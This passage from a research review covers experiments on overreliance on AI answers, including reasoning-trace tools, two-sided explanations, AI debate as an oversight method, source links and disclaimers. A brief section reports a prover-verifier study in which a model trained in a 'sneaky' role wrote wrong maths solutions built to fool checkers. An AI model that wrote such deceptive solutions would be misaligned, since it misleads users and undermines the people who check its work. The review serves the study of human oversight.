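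*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspect reasoning steps and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. One user traced an answer about baseball back to a statistic that DeepSeek R1 had described as uncertain. Later steps treated the statistic as established, although the trace contained no new evidence for it. A reader could easily miss this in a long trace, because the doubt and the confident conclusion may be far apart.

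Sixteen people rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The researchers didn't count how many errors the participants found, or compare them with people reading plain text. In a separate test on 13 traces, the tool flagged about 80% of the faulty steps, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. When GPT-5 was simply asked about each sentence, it flagged 66% of the faulty steps, and 43% of the steps it flagged were faulty. The researchers preferred to catch more errors even if that meant more false alarms, since a user can check a flagged step but may never find a faulty one that wasn't flagged.

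### Editing the reasoning

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) let users change a reasoning trace before the model answered. Their prototype, Hippo, turns DeepSeek R1's reasoning into a tree of topics. Users can edit, add or delete parts of the tree, and Hippo sometimes pauses while building it to prompt them for information. Sixteen people tried Hippo and an editable plain-text version on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents who were becoming confused.

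| Rating (1 to 7) | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 |

The differences were significant for everything in the table except caution. Seven people were more cautious with Hippo, seven were less cautious and two showed no difference. One person who had more trust in the response explained that they had already worked through the reasoning and expected the response to match their feedback.

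According to the abstract, Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous reasoning, but the study didn't measure this. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether people's extra confidence was justified. Someone who has edited a trace may be more confident because the response fits their own views, whether or not those views are right.

### Asking people to look for errors

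People caught far more errors in the experiments by Zhou and Lim than in the earlier question-answering experiments. When the explanation was wrong, only 35% of judgements were right in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues and 17% in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues.

The studies differ mainly in the task. In Zhou and colleagues' study, students had to decide whether each solution was wrong and, if so, where. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants were trying to answer a question with help from an AI's response, so they had no particular reason to go through the response step by step.

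In an experiment reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine answers and answers with minor or major fabrications. Adding a warning about possible inaccuracies, without changing the answers themselves, helped people detect the fabrications and did not significantly lower their belief in the genuine answers.

But asking people to judge an answer isn't enough if they can't check it. In the exam experiment, most people couldn't have solved the problems themselves, and those who saw DeepSeek R1's traces accepted 54% of the wrong answers even though they were paid for correct judgements. The high detection rates among university students are partly due to the choice of problems, since these students can check school maths.

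The share of wrong answers probably also affects how well people find errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images by whether they contained a target. They missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when targets were common. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. When 90% did, they raised false alarms on more than half of the images without one.

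In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, nine out of ten solutions were wrong, whereas a good chatbot might be wrong one time in ten or less. If rare errors in solutions are easier to miss, as rare targets are in image labeling, people would miss a larger share of errors in ordinary use than they did in the experiment, even if they tried just as hard.

### Checking tools and chat products

For people who already intend to look for errors, such as a teacher marking a model's solutions or an accountant reviewing its calculations, the evidence supports short steps, a way to trace each number and a requirement that the reviewer name the faulty step. The evidence is strongest for simple arithmetic, and a tool for other work would need to be tested separately.

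Such a test should include plenty of correct solutions, because false alarms matter more when errors are rarer. Suppose a model is right 90 times out of 100, and people flag solutions at the rates Lim and colleagues found. They would flag about 9 of the 10 wrong solutions with either plain text or least-to-most, but they would also flag about 7 correct solutions with plain text and 19 with least-to-most. If the difference in false alarms is real, someone who rechecked every flagged solution would do nearly twice as much work with least-to-most.

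Chat users have things to do besides checking for errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who were told to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot's help. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's replies. People whose work included more of it tended to skip the task's instructions and copy whole sections of the replies. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false information anyway.

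A better layout won't help people who don't read the reasoning. Eleven of Pang and colleagues' 16 participants said they rarely or never read it in ordinary use. Even in the study, people seldom changed the tree unprompted, but all of them responded when the model paused for their input. Pausing may therefore get a chat user's attention better than rearranging text, though it can annoy people or make them doubt the model. One participant felt that a model that needed confirmation so often couldn't be very good.

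## Do opposing arguments, sources or answering first reduce overreliance?

Opposing arguments and links to sources both seem to reduce overreliance, though people still accept many wrong answers. Opposing arguments also make people reject more right answers, so they help on average only if the model is often wrong. Links to good sources don't seem to make people reject more right answers, but most people never open the links. People who answer a question themselves before seeing the model's advice still follow a lot of wrong advice, and it is unclear how much answering first helps.

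### Arguments for and against an answer

A two-sided explanation includes the case against an answer, which an ordinary explanation leaves out. In a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, one group saw two short texts from ChatGPT for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. On claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, people judged 56% correctly with the two-sided version, compared with 35% with the ordinary one. Where the ordinary explanation was right, the two-sided version lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Both differences are statistically significant.

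If $p$ is the model's accuracy, the two-sided explanation is better when

$$0.73p + 0.56(1-p) > 0.87p + 0.35(1-p),$$

which simplifies to $0.21 > 0.35p$, or $p < 0.60$. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so people did better overall with its ordinary explanations. If a model were right 95% of the time and these rates stayed the same, people would reach 84% accuracy with ordinary explanations and 72% with two-sided ones.

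This loss may have arisen partly because the two-sided display left people to decide which argument to believe, while the ordinary explanation gave ChatGPT's verdict on the claim. People who read both arguments did better on both kinds of claim than people who saw only the claim, by 12 and 7 points, although the 7-point gain is less than one standard error.

Deciding between the texts for and against a claim could be easy or nearly impossible. ChatGPT argued against the true claim that one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It cited proposals for future missions as evidence of more than one visit, and wrote that 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader could dismiss both arguments. But for the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, ChatGPT wrote in one text that he ranks third and in the other that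 he ranks fifth. Nothing in the texts shows which is right, and some participants chose wrongly.

Si and colleagues read participants' reasons and found that 42% of judgements rested on which side seemed stronger. In another 27%, both texts supported the same verdict because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. That failure is a useful clue, but a model that can argue well for either side, including the false one, would not provide it.

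Palod and colleagues kept the model's answer on the screen and added arguments for and against it. People who saw both accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. Each change is 7.3 points, or about one standard error. The trace summary also improved both rates, by smaller amounts, although Palod and colleagues describe the display with arguments as the only one that did.

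The evidence is somewhat stronger when problems that people said they already knew how to solve are excluded. On the remaining problems, people shown two-sided explanations accepted 68.2% of right answers and 47.3% of wrong ones, based on counts reconstructed in the same way as for the reasoning traces. Their discrimination was therefore 20.9 points, compared with −5.8 points for people shown the answer alone. The gap between these two scores is about 2.5 standard errors if the judgements are independent, though this comparison was also unplanned.

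People who saw the full trace accepted about 7 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers than people who saw the two-sided explanation. Because half of the answers were wrong, these differences cancelled out, and user accuracy was 60.4% with either display. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, the trace would give higher user accuracy for any model that is right more than half the time.

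*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combined opposing arguments with a conversation. Its 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the chatbot, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. They answered once, questioned the chatbot freely and then answered again. Half of them read a model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation.

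Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, not a significant improvement. Always accepting the chatbot's direct answers would have given 75%. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, so the arguments probably reduced overreliance. But their stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 without the arguments.

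### Debates

In a debate, each side can also answer the other. AI safety researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two advisers argue for different answers over several rounds, and then a judge who can't independently check the facts picks one. Experimenters usually compare this setup with a single adviser, whom they tell to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

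Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. Advisers who had read the stories could show the judges short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Many of the human advisers came from New York University's debating team, and GPT-4 was the adviser in other sessions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser.

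Two newer experiments tested debate on factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies, including the history of supersonic aircraft. The table shows how often human judges ended up with the right answer:

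| | Advisers | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser in four of the five comparisons. The exception was GPT-4 in 2023, which was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges chose the right one 87% of the time, more often than when it argued for the right answer (74%). When human advisers argued alone for a wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

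Khan and colleagues made GPT-4 Turbo more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. In tests with language models as judges, this kind of selection made judges more accurate when they heard a debate and less accurate when they heard one adviser. Training on human approval also selects for persuasive text. If human judges respond the same way, adding an opposing adviser could make some of that persuasiveness help them judge answers more accurately.

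Judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the errors with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it. An opponent has a reason to produce that evidence, though in 46% of the errors in debates, the honest debater hadn't used the available evidence well. Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions during the debate didn't change their accuracy.

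Verified quotations were probably important too. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way of knowing. A chatbot arguing about a medical treatment could mislead a user in the same way unless its evidence came from a source the user trusted.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, debaters had no such quotations. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and fell slightly with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears, because the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups of that size, the final difference of 8.9 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

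The single adviser in all of these comparisons is also less reliable than a good chatbot, since it defends the wrong answer half the time. The figures for human advisers imply that judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest single adviser and 60% with a dishonest one. If so, a single adviser who was honest more than about 86% of the time would serve the judge at least as well as a debate did.

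### Links and passages

In the trivia experiment, Kim and colleagues gave some answers three links to web pages. The links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta, the invented AI system:

| | Theta right | Theta wrong | User accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
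| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the links brought back most of the overreliance. The second and fourth rows show the effect of adding links to a chatbot that already explains its answers. Agreement with wrong answers fell by 5.9 points, about 1.8 standard errors if the responses are independent, and agreement with right answers hardly changed.

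People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, accuracy was 37.0% among people who opened a link, 24.2% among people who had links but did not open them, and 19.5% where there were no links.

These differences don't measure the effect of clicking, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been suspicious or more careful. Some of the improvement may also have come without any clicks, since links made some participants suspicious of answers without them. One called their absence "a red flag". Judging answers this way would be harmful if a chatbot put links on wrong answers more often than on right ones, or if its links led nowhere.

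Links also made people more confident when the answer was wrong. When the response had no explanation, adding links raised their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although they were also right more often. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources might increase overreliance by making a response look trustworthy. They suggest putting the links above the explanation, where people might be more likely to use them, but they haven't tested this.

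Si and colleagues put the evidence itself on the screen. One group saw ChatGPT's explanation with citations, together with the ten Wikipedia passages behind it:

| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Adding passages to ChatGPT's explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was wrong, which is not statistically significant, and removed the explanation's main advantage, its speed. The paper concludes that the combination is no better than passages alone. The combination may have been slightly better on average. With ChatGPT right 78% of the time, the rates in the table give an average accuracy of about 77% for the combination and 74% for passages alone, a difference that could easily be chance. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw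 both were 11 points less accurate than people who saw only the passages.

Reading the evidence doesn't guarantee a good judgement. In one case, ChatGPT correctly rejected a claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times and listed the tours it had found. A participant who saw the list and the passages reported finding only a couple of tours, but judged the claim true. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people could research GPT-4's answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

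### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

Some displays are designed to make people think harder about the advice without giving them new evidence. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three of these with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult law-school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again.

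One group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, reminding them to verify it. Another saw words highlighted in red or pink if GPT-4o had given them a low probability when generating the text. A third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. For the admission questions, the table shows how often people adopted advice that differed from their own first answer:

| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Hidden answer |
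|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Difference | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

Highlighting and hidden answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the correct advice. Only the disclaimer appeared to both reduce overreliance and lead people to follow more of the correct advice. Bo and colleagues write in their abstract that the displays generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. That is a fair summary, but the disclaimer significantly improved their overall measure of appropriate reliance on these questions (p = 0.04).

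That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It comes from two questions and was the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons on that measure. It did not appear when people estimated the contents of jars, and final accuracy on the admission questions did not differ significantly between the groups. The same sentence followed both right and wrong advice, so people couldn't use it to decide which advice to reject. It could only prompt them to check, and people who see it on every answer may soon stop noticing it.

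The problem with highlighting is that people may take a word in red for a doubtful claim. A model can give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well, even when its confidence in the answer is high. Participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice, and it made them feel less confident.

Hiding the answer worked badly in the jar task. The researchers removed the last calculation from GPT-4o's advice, so people had to do it themselves to learn what number the advice recommended, and many seem not to have done so. When moving towards the recommendation would have improved their estimate, 91% of people moved at least slightly towards it with ordinary advice, compared with 67% when the number was hidden. When the advice would not have helped, the share fell from 85% to 57%. Hiding the number also almost doubled the time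 people spent on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against what they expect to gain.

### Answering first

Overreliance remained common in the experiments by Bo and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, even though everyone answered first and so could notice when they disagreed with the model and think about it.

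On the admission questions, people who saw ordinary advice switched from their own answer to a wrong one from GPT-4o 56% of the time. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people initially rated the chatbot's direct answer about 53% likely to be right, and 81% likely after talking to it. In the hiring experiment, showing the AI's reasoning still raised agreement with its recommendations.

These results show that answering first doesn't eliminate overreliance. Overreliance might have been even higher without a first answer, but none of the three experiments had a group that saw the advice straight away. Bo and colleagues expected it to be higher, and describe answering first as a possible remedy in its own right. To test this, researchers would need to give everyone the same advice and have only half of them answer beforehand.

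The benefit of answering first probably depends on how much people know. In Recchia and colleagues' study, first answers were right only 55% of the time, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist a confident chatbot. People may also hold on to a wrong first answer. On the admission questions, they ignored 34% of the correct advice that differed from their first answers.

Questioning the chatbot gave some people better grounds for disagreeing with it. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people still finished with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72 cases, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself or had worked out the answer from information it gave them. In another 20, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation. The rest included lucky guesses and slips.

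### Questions and easily checked solutions

A system can also ask questions instead of explaining. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether arguments about divisive topics were logically valid. They were better at recognising flawed arguments when the AI asked a question that pointed to the problem than when it explained the problem. The AI was always right, so the experiment couldn't show whether questions would help people reject wrong advice. A question based on a mistaken judgement could also mislead people.

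Another approach is to train the model to write text that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded a larger model for right solutions that the small one accepted. They also trained the larger model in a "sneaky" role, rewarding it for wrong solutions that the small one accepted.

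As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The training therefore also produced a model that was better at deceiving people, and users benefit only if they get the helpful version. Unlike in the approval training studied by Wen and colleagues, the helpful model was rewarded only if its solution was right. That requires problems with known answers, which are easy to find in school maths but much harder to find for most of what people ask a chatbot.

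### Ranking the remedies

The table compares an ordinary explanation with each display that a chatbot could add today. The last column gives the model accuracy below which the display would improve people's judgements, if the measured rates held. In the rows for Si and colleagues, accepting an answer means reaching the same verdict as ChatGPT's ordinary explanation.

| Change to an ordinary explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Helps if accuracy is below |
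|---|---|---|---|
| Add links (Kim and colleagues) | +2 points | −6 points | any level |
| Add passages (Si and colleagues) | 0 | −8 | any level |
| Replace it with links (Kim and colleagues) | −5 | −15 | 75% |
| Argue both sides (Palod and colleagues) | −6 | −11 | 64% |
| Argue both sides (Si and colleagues) | −14 | −21 | 60% |

The best evidence is for links to accurate sources. In the largest of these experiments on displays, Kim and colleagues found that links reduced overreliance without making people reject more right answers. The effect was modest, and it may disappear if the sources are poor. Full passages showed a similar pattern in a much smaller experiment, but they take longer to read.

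Debate has produced the largest improvements, and several teams have found them with human judges. But the clearest results depended on verified quotations and on questions where a single adviser was wrong half the time. None of the participants used an ordinary chatbot, and a user with a quick question may not want to read three rounds of argument.

Two-sided explanations rank below debate. They reduced acceptance of wrong answers in both experiments that compared them with one-sided explanations, and the results from Recchia and colleagues also suggest this effect. There is reasonably consistent evidence both that they work and that they have drawbacks. Disclaimers have one promising result, based on two questions. Highlighting and hidden answers reduced overreliance on those questions mainly by making people more reluctant to follow any advice. Experiments are still needed that can measure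 how answering first and asking questions affect overreliance, and training models to write checkable text has yet to be tested outside school maths.

The ranking could change if accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and people respond as they did in Si and colleagues' experiment. Switching to two-sided explanations would make them reject about 12.6 more right answers and catch about 2.1 more wrong ones. The switch would reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong answer did more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one.
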